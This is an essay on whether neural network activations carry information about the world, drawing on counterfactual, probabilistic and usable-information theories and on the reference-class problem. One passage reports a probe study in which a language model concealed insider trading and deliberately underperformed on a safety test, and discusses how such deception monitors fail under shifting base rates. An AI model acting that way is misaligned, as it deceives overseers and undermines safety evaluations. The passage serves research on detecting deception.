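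The word "non-vacuously" is needed to handle necessary truths. On Lewis's view, a counterfactual with an impossible first half is automatically true. Without the restriction, every event would carry the information that 3 is the cube root of 27, because 3 can't fail to be the cube root of 27. Dretske's theory has a similar difficulty, which he dealt with by limiting the theory to contingent facts. The restriction matters when a researcher looks for a unit in a language model that fires for true arithmetical statements. The unit's activation can carry the information that *the statement in this prompt* is true, since the prompt might have contained a false one, but not the information that 3 is the cube root of 27.

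The theory suits deterministic networks in one respect. Unlike proportions, we can use it to decide whether the unit's firing carries information in the case of a single picture. Suppose the 90 dog pictures that made our detector fire would, without their dogs, set it off as often as other dogless pictures do, one time in twenty. Then for four or five of them the unit would have fired anyway, perhaps because of a furry rug, and its firing carries no information about the dog. For the other 85 or so, it does carry that information. The 45 false alarms don't, since there was no dog. These results don't require P(dog | fires) to be 1, and they would be the same for each picture if dogs were more or less common.

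But the theory doesn't avoid the triviality result. If no two pictures give a layer exactly the same activations, then any change in the picture would have changed the activations. So if the number of black pixels had been even, the activations would have been different, and on this theory they therefore carry the information that it is odd. Here too, somebody has to group activations into types to avoid triviality.

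### Editing the picture

Counterfactuals are usually hard to check because nobody can rerun history, but with a network we can at least rerun the network link. We can remove the dog from the picture, run the edited version through the same weights, and see whether the unit still fires. This gives an exact answer for any picture we choose, but it is hard to decide which picture to use.

Suppose the original image shows a spaniel on a lawn. We could cover the spaniel with a grey rectangle, fill the gap with grass, or put a fox in its place. The unit might not fire for the grass, fire for the fox, and respond unpredictably to the rectangle, which is unlike anything in its training data. On Cohen and Meskin's theory, whether the firing carried information about a dog depends on which of these alternatives is closest to what actually happened.

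Maudlin (2004) makes the general point with an example about particles. A particle Q hits a particle P, and the surroundings are full of devices that track Q's path and are set to launch other particles at P if Q strays. We can't say what would have happened if Q had not hit P, because nobody has specified how Q fails to hit P or exactly what the devices would do. "If there had been no dog" is incomplete in the same way.

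Measuring similarity in pixels, and taking the edit that changes them least, is a poor way to avoid the choice. The smallest change that turns a picture of a dog into a picture of something else will usually produce a near-dog, such as a very dog-like wolf or a stuffed toy. A detector that fires for the original will often fire for the edited picture too. By this standard, a firing would often fail to carry information about dogs even when the detector never makes a mistake on ordinary photographs.

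The smallest change in the world, rather than in the file, is probably that the spaniel wandered off a minute earlier. This changes thousands of pixels, because the dog and its shadow are gone and the grass where it lay is no longer flat. Schaffer reviews counterexamples to Lewis's view and thinks they show that we must hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the thing we are changing. This gives a usable rule for editing, which is to keep the bench and the weather and remove the dog and all its effects. A counterfactual account of information would then depend on facts about causes, but that seems acceptable for a theory that only has to avoid relying on minds.

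The rule still doesn't always determine what replaces the dog. If a camera takes a picture only when an animal walks past, then without the dog there might have been no picture, or a picture of the next animal to come by. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, would settle this by "rewinding" the universe to a time when the absence of the dog had a reasonable probability, and then asking how probable the outcome is given that absence. How far back to go would depend on the dynamics of the street, not on the interests of whoever asks. But the answer then depends on how probable empty lawns and foxes are, so the proposal needs something much like an input distribution.

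### Whether the conditional is an improvement

Cohen and Meskin counted it as an advantage of their theory that it assumed less about what exists. Hilmi Demir denied this advantage in a 2008 critique. A theory based on counterfactuals doesn't need the propensities or endless runs of pictures that a theory based on probabilities does, but it has to assume that there are facts about things that never happened, and it isn't obvious that this is a smaller assumption.

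Whether counterfactuals let us avoid probabilities depends partly on what makes counterfactuals true. On Lewis's view, it is how closely worlds resemble each other, so chances needn't be involved. Leitgeb (2012) instead bases the semantics of counterfactuals on chance, because chance seems to be the one objective kind of possibility that science recognises. If this is right, a theory that appeals to counterfactuals replaces one use of probability with another, and the question of where the probabilities come from remains. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, criticises such "probabilities first" accounts and finds it surprising that conditionals should get this special treatment when other parts of language apparently don't. Anyone who uses counterfactuals to avoid probabilities has to agree with Hájek in rejecting these accounts, and must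 still explain what the counterfactual facts are.

Demir also argued that the theory violates a principle about conjunction, but the objection fails on Lewis's semantics. The principle is that a signal that carries the information that B, and also the information that C, should carry the information that B and C. Violating it would be a serious flaw, since Dretske demanded certainty partly to protect it.

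The negation of "B and C" is "not both B and C", which is weaker than "neither B nor C". Suppose that a unit fires when a picture contains an even number of objects, and that the picture shows only a dog and a bench. If we remove either one, one object is left and the unit doesn't fire. If we remove both, no objects are left, and since zero is even, the unit fires. So "if there had been neither a dog nor a bench, the unit would not have fired" is false. But the theory uses a different counterfactual, about what would have happened if there had not been both.

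Lewis's semantics guarantees that a signal carrying the information that B and the information that C also carries the information that B and C. In any closest world w where B and C don't both hold, either B or C fails. If B fails, then w is also one of the closest worlds without B, because any closer world without B would also be a closer world where B and C don't both hold. The signal carries the information that B, so it is absent from w. The same argument applies if C fails. The signal is therefore absent from all the closest worlds where B and C don't both hold, which is the condition for carrying the information that B and C.

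Other principles do fail. According to the blog post, the standard logic of counterfactuals conflicts with some straightforward properties of information flow. We can construct an example with a camera that photographs every animal that passes on a path. The local animals are red foxes and spaniels, and nearly all the spaniels are black. Today a rare red spaniel passes, and a unit that responds to red fur turns on. If the animal had not been a red spaniel, it would most likely have been a black one, and the unit would have stayed off. The firing therefore carries the information that the animal is a red spaniel. But suppose a fox would have come along if no dog had. Then the unit would have fired anyway, so the firing doesn't carry the information that the animal is a dog, even though every spaniel is a dog.

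This is a strange result, since every red spaniel is a dog. Dretske's explanation in terms of laws avoids it, because a law that rules out firing without a red spaniel also rules out firing without a dog. On his account, anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and information passes along a chain of signals without loss. On the counterfactual theory, neither is guaranteed, because "if it had not been a red spaniel" and "if it had not been a dog" may refer to different possible worlds. For someone who wants to say what a unit represents, this seems a worse problem than the two that Demir raised.

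Scarantino objected in 2008 that the theory also misses genuine cases of information. Suppose a peanut is under one of four shells, and an observer has already seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty. When someone turns over shell 3 and finds it empty, the observer learns that the peanut is under shell 4. According to the theory, shell 3's being empty carries this information only if the following conditional is true: if the peanut had not been under shell 4, shell 3 would not have been empty. But the peanut might have been under shell 1 or shell 2, and then shell 3 would still have been empty. Scarantino adds that it is unclear what would make the conditional true or false, or how we could find out.

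Cohen and Meskin had anticipated the case. They wanted information to be the same for everyone, so on their view an observer who has looked under the other shells and one who hasn't receive the same information from shell 3. If only the better-informed observer comes to know where the peanut is, that is because of what they learned earlier. In a 2008 reply to Demir and Scarantino, they maintained that their theory remains a useful account of information. Dretske's appeal to laws has a similar problem with the peanut. Scarantino points out that Dretske's original definition made the probability 1 given the signal *and* what the receiver already knows, whereas the explanation in terms of laws leaves that knowledge out, and no law of nature requires a peanut to be under shell 4 whenever shell 3 is empty.

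## Probabilities relative to a user's data

The peanut example is easier to explain if probabilities are relative to the data an observer already has, because the same discovery can then give two observers different information. For an observer who knows only that the peanut is under one of four shells, finding shell 3 empty raises the probability that it is under shell 4 from 1/4 to 1/3. For an observer who has also seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty, finding shell 3 empty raises that probability from 1/2 to 1.

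### Changing a probability

Scarantino's theory starts from this idea. A signal r carries information about s being F, relative to background data d, if and only if

P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d).

Here d is a set of propositions that somebody may or may not know. To explain an animal's behavior, we use the data available to that animal, but we can also ask what a signal indicates relative to invented data. A signal can carry information about a condition without making it certain, and the information is negative if the signal makes the condition less probable.

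The amount of information is log₂ of the ratio of the first probability to the second. Suppose d has the dog detector's proportions, with dogs in a tenth of the pictures. A firing then carries log₂(0.67/0.1), or 2.7 bits, about dogs, and silence carries −3.1 bits. If half of the pictures in d show dogs, a firing carries only 0.9 bits, because a dog was more likely to begin with. The average of these amounts over all combinations of signal and condition is the mutual information, 0.27 bits in the first case. The log ratio also gives a figure for each individual signal, which Dretske found lacking in averages.

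When a fox sets off the dog detector, the firing also carries 2.7 bits about dogs, although no dog is there. Scarantino defends this against the view that information must be true. His example is a rat that has learned to expect an electric shock after a bell. Once in a thousand trials, sugar pellets follow the bell instead, and the rat still freezes. For information to explain the freezing, the bell must carry information about shocks in that trial too. Similarly, the layers after the dog detector receive the same signal whether a fox or a dog produced it.

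### Two readings of the probability

If people could assign whatever probabilities they liked, information would be subjective. Scarantino therefore favours two interpretations of probability and doesn't choose between them. On the *inductive* interpretation, which Rudolf Carnap developed, a probability is a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. It is something like a degree of logical entailment, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Frequencies in the world matter only if they are part of the evidence.

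On the *objective Bayesian* interpretation, the probability is the degree of belief that is rational given the evidence. Subjective Bayesians require only that a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, so two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence without either being wrong. Objective Bayesians add constraints to rule this out.

Neither interpretation requires an event to be repeatable. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan used two examples of unrepeated events to argue against theories based on correlation. A particular bomb is fizzing, so it is about to explode, and Suzy's mitten lies on the path to the side door, so Suzy is home from school. Scarantino replies that the fizzing makes it more reasonable to expect the explosion, that the mitten makes it more reasonable to expect Suzy to be home, and that this is all the correlation we need. A single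 firing of the dog detector has no probability on a frequency view, but it has one here. Relative to the data above, the probability that this picture shows a dog is 0.67.

Scarantino also claims that information is objective once the data are fixed. A tree is climbable relative to a squirrel, and a car moves at 60 miles an hour relative to an observer, but neither is a matter of opinion. The claim is convincing for the dog detector because we included all the relevant proportions in d. With poorer data, there may not be one right number. If a user knows only that the input is a photograph, Ismael's point about dividing up the possibilities applies, and the probability of a dog might be 1/2 (a dog or no dog) or 1/3 (a dog, some other animal, or neither). So the claim seems most convincing when d already contains something like an input distribution.

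The user's data d can also include too much. If d includes the picture, the firing doesn't change the user's probabilities for which picture went in. If d includes the weights, and the signal is the exact activations of a whole layer, a perfectly rational reasoner can usually deduce which picture went in. Making probabilities relative to data therefore doesn't avoid the triviality result unless we also limit what the user can work out.

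### Signs as food

Limits of this sort are central to Millikan's later account of signs. *Natural Signs* (Millikan, 2012) treats natural information as an *affordance*, something the environment offers to a particular kind of animal. Grass is food for a cow but not for a cat, because their stomachs work differently. Similarly, a track in the snow is a sign only for an animal that can use it.

The change was more gradual than it looks. Millikan had earlier explained natural signs by correlations that persist for a reason, but she also required the correlation to be strong enough to have influenced how the sign was used, through evolution or learning. Stegmann points out that, taken literally, this means the world contains only correlations, which become information for the organisms that exploit them.

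*Summary Notes*, Bar-On's notes on Millikan's 2017 book *Beyond Concepts*, lists what an animal needs in order to use a sign. The animal must live where the sign correlates with what it signifies, and it must be able to recognise the sign and collect enough examples. It must also be able to read other signs that might mark the limits of the relevant class. Where the animal lives partly plays the role of an input distribution, while recognising the sign is an ability. Millikan's account of the user therefore supplies both the distribution and the limits that a theory of activations needs.

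Scarantino and Millikan both give up Dretske's idea that information exists independently of any possible user. Scarantino also gives up explaining knowledge in terms of information, arguing that no theory can achieve all of Dretske's aims. If information is what we can learn from a signal, it has to vary with the data we already have. Millikan gives up less. Bar-On describes Millikan's view as a compromise, on which information exists before anyone interprets it but is defined by its capacity to be interpreted.

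### Who uses an activation?

The user of tracks is the animal that reads them, but it's less clear who uses an activation. The later layers compute with it, and a researcher may train a probe on it. The person who reads the network's answer never sees the activation, but relies on what the later layers computed from it.

These users can get different information from the same activation. *What do your logits know?* mentions work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model's internal states although the model had given a wrong one. The probes could use information that didn't reach the reader. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

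*From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares two users of each layer of a language model. The first is a probe trained to predict the next token, scored by its improvement over a baseline that uses only token frequencies. This score measures what is available to a decoder trained for the task. Applying the model's own output step to the same layer gives a second score, which measures what the model's readout would get from that layer.

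*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four questions: whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful, whether it has a usable format, and whether the system uses it. The signals that leave the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could identify the object from them. For a rat in a maze, the texture of the walls might be easy to decode but of no use for finding the food.

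Which user matters depends on what we want to explain. If we ask why the network called a wolf a dog, the relevant user is its later layers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) similarly holds that a state's content depends on the parts of the system that use the state as well as on what produces it. If we ask whether a hospital could detect a disease from a network's activations, a probe may be the right user, even if the network does not use the information.

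### Limiting the decoder

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of how much information a user with limited computing power can get out of a signal. It starts with the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. These carry a lot of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't.

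To measure this, we choose a family V of predictors that the user can employ, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f takes a signal x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every answer y. The *predictive conditional V-entropy* is the smallest average penalty that any member of the family achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since there may be no single best predictor.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no signal. The *usable information* is the difference:

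I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose two units are each on for half of the pictures, independently of each other, and a picture shows a dog exactly when one unit is on and the other is off. Together the units determine whether there is a dog, so they carry 1 bit about it. A linear decoder turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. The best it can do here is answer 0.5 for every picture, so its usable information is zero. Now suppose the next layer keeps both units and adds a third that is on only when both are on. Adding the first two activations and subtracting twice the third gives 1 for every dog and 0 otherwise, so a linear decoder can now get the full bit.

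The second layer has no more Shannon information than the first, as the data processing inequality requires, but it has more usable information. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it explains why a network's layers are useful. Real networks show similar changes. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) gave greyscale pictures to models that combine a vision network with a language model. In two of them, linear probes recovered the object and its usual colour poorly from the vision network but much better from the layers after it. Those layers receive the picture only through the vision network, so the difference must come from the format of the information.

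This is also how usable information avoids the triviality result. A linear decoder cannot look up each picture's activations in a catalogue, so it may be able to detect dogs but not whether the number of black pixels is odd. It may also be able to detect dogs from the activations of a trained network but not from those of a random one.

This escape depends on having enough pictures. On 4,000 inputs, a linear decoder reading a layer with 4,096 activations can fit any yes-or-no labels, barring special coincidences among the activations. If those inputs are the whole class, as on finite frequentism, every property is usable again. Xu and colleagues prove that the usable information estimated from a sample approaches the true value as the sample grows, and that richer decoder families need larger samples. But the theorem assumes that the sample comes from some distribution, and the definition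 of usable information averages over that same distribution, so specifying the decoder doesn't explain where the probabilities come from.

Later work has extended the measure to single cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's, uses a *pointwise* version. This is log₂ of the ratio of two probabilities for the correct answer, the one given by the best predictor with the signal over the one given by the best predictor without it. It has the same form as Scarantino's measure, with a limited predictor in place of a perfectly rational believer. The value can be negative. When a fox sets off the dog detector, the probability of the right answer, "no dog", falls from 0.9 to 0.33, which gives −1.4 bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that usable information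 from an activation to a condition generally differs from usable information from the condition to the activation, whereas mutual information is symmetric.

### Harding's test

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns a user-relative notion of information into an experiment. Under Harding's three criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input when the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and an activation can misrepresent the property.

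The information criterion is met if we can find a probe whose average loss on new examples is below a chosen threshold. The loss is again −log₂ of the probability given to the right answer, and its expected value can't be smaller than the uncertainty that remains given the activations. Suppose half the sentences in a task have a plural subject, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about whether the subject is plural. The probabilities come from the task's inputs, so a sentiment test and a code-completion test give different distributions.

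A language model's activations contain nearly everything about the prompt, so the lower bound alone would be unremarkable. The restrictions on the probe make the test informative. Harding discusses a common check in which researchers randomly scramble the labels and reject any type of probe that can learn the scrambled labels, since such a probe must be memorising.

Harding holds that an individual message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, and measures the information in a single activation by how certain a successful probe is when given that activation. I think Harding is right that the information is relative to a way of decoding, but wrong to measure it by the probe's certainty.

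A firing that raises the probability of a dog from 0.1 to 0.67 leaves the probe's prediction quite uncertain, so it scores lower than an activation for which the probe just outputs the base rate of 0.1. Scarantino's ratio avoids this because it compares the probability with its value before the firing.

Harding would test for use by altering the activation so that probes become less certain about the property but keep their predictions about other properties, then checking whether the output gets worse. The test for misrepresentation is to move the activation towards the correct value and check whether the output improves. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activation to indicate a noun corrects the judgement, that supports this explanation.

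Both tests use probes as stand-ins for the later layers. We know every calculation those layers perform, but not which probe best describes what they extract, and Harding calls the choice of plausible stand-ins an open problem. For example, one method removes everything that linear probes can extract about a property, yet non-linear probes can still recover it. Whether the information is gone depends on whether the later layers are more like the linear probes or the non-linear ones.

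### Does the user bring meaning back in?

The project was to explain what thoughts are about without relying on belief or content. On the objective Bayesian reading, information depends on what it is rational to believe, so explaining beliefs in terms of information is circular. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* makes the related point that an informational theory of content is suitably naturalistic only if information has nothing to do with knowledge, whereas Millikan describes a natural sign as "at root an epistemic notion".

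The inductive reading looks safer, since a relation between propositions can hold without any believer, but it requires us to say which data count. If d includes the false proposition that the unit fires only on Tuesdays, then relative to d, a firing carries the information that it is Tuesday. We could choose d to get the same result for any other condition. We could allow only data that the user has, but having data about dogs seems to require states that are about dogs. Scarantino hopes to ground representation in natural information, so this is a difficulty for the larger project, though not for the definition.

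We can avoid circularity by describing the user in terms of its abilities. Biologists can explain why grass is food for cows by describing cows' stomachs, without mentioning what cows think. Similarly, a family of predictors is a set of functions, and the later layers compute one particular function, so usable information relative to them doesn't presuppose any content. A probe's labels, however, come from people who already know what dogs are. Probes can still be used to measure information, but their labels can't be part of an explanation of how the network came to represent dogs.

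### Can a layer have background data?

Scarantino's definition requires a probability before the signal and one after it. A person can have both, but a layer has only weights that data have shaped. For example, a person who knows that one picture in ten shows a dog can correct a network's 0.95 probability of a dog to 0.67.

In a simple case we can look for the data in the weights. Put a single output after the dog detector and let a be 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't. The output is

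1 / (1 + e^−(wa + b)),

where w is a weight and b is a constant called the *bias*. Training on pictures of which half show dogs gives w = 5.1 and b = −2.3, and the output is 0.95 for a firing and 0.10 for silence. If a tenth of the pictures show dogs, w is still 5.1, but b falls to −4.4, and the outputs become 0.67 and 0.01. Changing the base rate changes only the bias, so it is tempting to say that the bias is where the layer keeps its background data.

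But we can't recover the base rate from the bias. The outputs would also be 0.95 and 0.10 if 30% of the training pictures showed dogs and a different unit fired for 24% of all pictures. A firing would then carry 1.7 bits about dogs instead of 0.9. The weights determine the probability after the signal but not the one before it, so they don't determine how much information the signal carries. They do determine that a firing raises the probability, because the earlier probability must lie between 0.10 and 0.95 if the unit sometimes fires and sometimes doesn't.

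Usable information has the same gap. The baseline H_V(Y) is defined for a predictor that receives no signal, but the later layers always receive one. *From Representation to Readout* computes the baseline from how often each token appears in its training examples.

Language models come closer to having background data, because they can receive it in the prompt. If a prompt begins by stating that all the photographs come from a dog show, the later layers can combine the activations for that sentence with those for a particular picture. We could then run the model with and without the picture and compare the probabilities it gives to "dog". Both probabilities would come from the model itself, and the sentence would play roughly the role of d in Scarantino's definition. However, how much the sentence changes the answer still depends on the weights, and a model trained to ignore such sentences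 could not use the data in its prompt.

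## Which inputs count: the reference-class problem for activations

A *reference class* is the class of cases over which we take a probability. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and nothing about the event determines which one to use. This is the *reference-class problem*. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a puzzle from Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 of them pay. Alfred was in the crowd, and we want the probability that he got in without paying. Based on the whole crowd, it is 0.99. But Alfred is a former boy scout, and 9 of the 10 former scouts at the rodeo paid, which gives 0.1. He is also Canadian, and 2 of the 3 Canadians paid, which gives 0.33. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout in the crowd, so we have no statistics for the most specific class.

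(With exactly these numbers, Alfred did pay. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer belongs to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people paid, the puzzle stands.)

Each firing of the dog detector is in Alfred's position, since the picture that caused it also belongs to many classes at once.

### A problem for every reading of probability

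Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* argues that the problem isn't limited to frequentism, although only frequentists define probability by counting the members of a class. It also arises for long-run propensities, because a propensity belongs to repeatable conditions and a single firing happens under many sets of conditions. The camera on the lamp post photographs a street, a street on a Saturday, and a street on a rainy Saturday. Each set of conditions may tend to produce photographs of dogs at a different rate.

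On Carnap's inductive (or logical) reading, a probability depends on the evidence we choose. Carnap advised using all the evidence one has. That helps a person making a decision, but not someone who wants to know what a unit indicates independently of any observer. Subjectivists who require degrees of belief to follow known frequencies also face the reference-class problem, because they must say which frequencies.

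The lawful reading has its own reference-class problem, though Hájek's argument doesn't single out that reading. Choosing Dretske's channel conditions, for instance by holding the fence around the dog park fixed, amounts to choosing which cases count.

Some interpretations of probability avoid the reference-class problem. A strict subjectivist requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another, so there is no correct class to find. A single-case propensity theorist can treat the chance of one event as a basic fact that isn't relative to any class. Hájek calls such views "no-theory" theories, because they leave it obscure why probability should guide anyone's inferences or actions. For activations, strict subjectivism makes whether a unit carries information about dogs depend on somebody's opinions. Under the propensity view, there may be a fact about the chance,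 but every method of estimating it still counts cases in some class.

*The propensity theory*, a 2007 paper in *Synthese*, restates the theory using Judea Pearl's work on causality and presents this as a solution to both Humphreys's paradox and the reference-class problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) follows Hájek instead. It argues that replacing propensities with degrees of belief doesn't help, because the real difficulty is understanding which objective considerations should constrain our degrees of belief.

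Hájek proposes taking conditional probability as basic. The picture then has a probability of showing a dog only given some condition, just as a place is north only of some other place. This removes the metaphysical puzzle about which probability is the true one, but Hájek concedes that a practical puzzle remains, since someone who has to act still needs to know which condition to use. On this proposal, "the unit carries information about dogs" is incomplete. An interpretability researcher can complete it by naming a data set, but a theory of content has to explain why one completion matters more than the others.

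### Millikan's bacterium

Millikan's best-known example of the problem is a bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows it north reaches deeper water, which suits it because there is less oxygen. In the southern hemisphere the field slopes the other way, and the local bacteria swim in the opposite direction.

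If a bacterium's magnets point north, the probability that there is less oxygen in that direction depends on which waters we count. It is close to 1 if we count only northern waters, and about one-half if we count the whole ocean, with as many bacteria in the south as in the north. Nothing in the idea of a correlation rules out stranger regions. Scarantino reports that Millikan imagines a star of David, 2,343 miles in area, with this one bacterium at its centre.

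Millikan used the example against the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who had defined "correlational information" in terms of chances within some region. Millikan objected that without a rule for picking the region, the definition doesn't pick out anything definite. Millikan proposed replacing it with "locally recurrent natural information", in which a sign belongs to a limited area where its connection with what it signifies keeps recurring.

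Gerrymandering is even easier with pictures than with oceans. Of the dog detector's 135 firings, 90 come from pictures with dogs. By leaving pictures out, we can move that proportion anywhere from 0 to 1, and with enough tags, dates and folder names to choose from, we can probably find a description that makes the selection look reasonable.

### Six candidates for a network

For a network, the candidates include some that have no parallel in the bacterium's life. Each stage of training supplies a class of inputs. For example, the developers of a model that takes pictures and text might first *pretrain* it on a huge, general collection of captioned web pictures. They might then *fine-tune* it on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose, such as questions about photographs from vets' clinics. Next might come *reinforcement learning*, in which the model advises simulated pet owners and a scoring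 program rewards good advice.

In reinforcement learning, the reference class depends partly on the model, because the model's replies affect what the simulated owners say next and its earlier words are part of its input. The class also shifts during training as the weights change.

The reference class could also be the pictures that a researcher collects to study the finished model, which may be unlike anything from training, or the inputs that customers send, perhaps from cameras on their front doors. Or it could be the present context, meaning the conversation that the model is processing now. The context may contain only a dozen pictures, but these could be the most relevant ones. If a customer has explained that the neighbour's tame fox visits every evening, the pictures in that conversation have a base rate for foxes different from that of any training set.

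P(dog | fires) varies greatly among these classes. In the table, the pretraining pictures have the dog detector's original figures. The fine-tuning pictures differ only in their base rate, which is higher because clinics see many dogs. We assume for simplicity that the detector itself stays the same after each stage. The door cameras take most of their pictures at night, when the detector misses half of the dogs and fires on more things that aren't dogs.

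| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Door cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a dog | 10% | 60% | 2% |
| Unit fires when there is a dog | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Unit fires when there is no dog | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Probability of a dog when it fires | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.11 |

The last figure is 0.02 × 0.5 divided by (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.08). An engineer who knew that only 2% of the door-camera pictures show dogs, but kept the firing rates from pretraining, would get 0.27, more than twice the right answer. So correcting for the base rate is not enough when the kinds of dogs, lighting and background also change.

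Firing raises the probability of a dog in all three classes. By Scarantino's log ratio, a firing carries 2.7 bits about dogs in pretraining and 2.5 bits at the front door, although most firings at the front door are false alarms. It carries only 0.7 bits in fine-tuning, where firings are almost always right. But in a class made up of pictures of hairless dogs and wolves, the unit may well fire more often for the wolves, and a firing would then make a dog *less* probable.

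### Experiments in which the class changes the verdict

An early example of this problem in a real model involved BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A common way to interpret a unit is to collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for a theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for the same units with several collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and sets of questions. A unit could show a clear theme in one collection and a different, equally clear theme in another, and so could an arbitrary combination of units. They called this an *interpretability illusion* and attributed it partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The sentences in Wikipedia that most activate a unit do have something in common, but that theme describes the unit's behavior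 on Wikipedia and may not hold for other text.

Work on detecting whether a model treats a statement as true gives a more precise example. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes trained on activations for true and false statements and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways, for example to statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found two relevant directions (weighted sums of many units) in the activations. One separates true statements from false ones generally, while the other separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. Using both directions, they classified simple statements with 94% accuracy.

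Suppose, as an idealisation, that the negation-sensitive direction is positive for exactly the true affirmative statements and the false negated ones, and that half of the statements of each kind are true. In a collection of affirmative statements, the direction carries 1 bit about truth, the maximum, and a positive value means "true". In a collection of negated statements, it also carries 1 bit, but a positive value means "false". If the two kinds are equally common, it carries 0 bits, and if one statement in ten is negated, it carries 0.53 bits. The weights are the same in every case. More data from one collection would not show that the result fails in another, because the result is correct for the collection it came from.

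A probe can still work when the class of inputs changes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material, such as a model's responses to instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested them on more realistic cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. Across the test sets, the probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

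Those numbers are forward probabilities measured on two different classes of input, the 1% on ordinary chat and the 95% on the deception tests. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive where we use the probe, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, compared with about 99% if half of the responses are deceptive. The 1% also may not hold for honest conversations *about* lying, which are neither ordinary chat nor deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising but not yet a robust defence.

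Input length alone can affect how well a probe works. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues studied probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing kinds of probe struggled when moved from short inputs to long ones, so the researchers designed new kinds. They concluded that probes need varied training data as well as a better design to work across the situations found in real use.

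Tools for finding features also depend on a choice of reference class. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a long list of features from another network's activations, with only a few active for any input. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained some of these on a small chat model's activations for general text and others on its activations for conversations. They then tested whether the autoencoders could rebuild a direction already known to be involved in the model's refusals of harmful requests. The autoencoders trained on conversations could rebuild it from a few interpretable features, while those trained on general text did much worse. A researcher who had used only general text might have concluded that the model has no simple feature for refusal.

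Barez and colleagues write that research on probes between 2016 and 2019 produced "a rich catalogue of information" present in activations, and that we should be careful what we conclude from it. The experiments above suggest one precaution, which is to list every entry in the catalogue with the data set it came from.

### The samples that the user sampled

If the reference-class problem is more than bookkeeping, there must be a principled reason to prefer one class. Millikan held that treating natural information as an affordance for a particular animal solves the problem. In 2013, Millikan specified that the relevant class is "the very samples sampled by the animal or species" that uses the sign. Northern bacteria have sampled northern waters, so the class includes those waters but not the star of David.

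Scarantino finds the idea insightful but thinks it should be more general. Sampled frequencies are one kind of background data. Others include laws of nature and the fact that Suzy's violin recital ends at three. Events that have never happened before also have no sampled frequency.

If we treat the rest of the model as the dog detector's user and the training inputs as that user's samples, we still have to decide how to combine the several training stages of the model we imagined. If we pool them and count each picture once, the largest stage dominates the probabilities. Suppose the model was trained on a billion pictures in pretraining and a million in fine-tuning. Adding the fine-tuning pictures moves P(dog | fires) only from 0.667 to 0.668. Yet developers fine-tune because a relatively small collection can change a model's behaviour a great deal. We could instead weight each picture by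 its effect on the model's weights, but then the class no longer consists simply of the samples, and we need a theory of how to measure the effect.

A second complication, which hardly arises for the bacterium, is that the weights were changing during pretraining, so the unit that now detects dogs may have fired for something else then, or for nothing in particular. We could count the signals the later layers actually received, but much of that record is about a different detector. We could instead run the finished model on the old pictures, which gives a clean frequency, but the later layers never received most of those signals.

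Millikan's proposal works best when someone trains a probe. The sample is then exactly the probe's training set, and the activations in it come from the finished model. But the answer is then about the probe rather than the network.

### The region where a function was acquired

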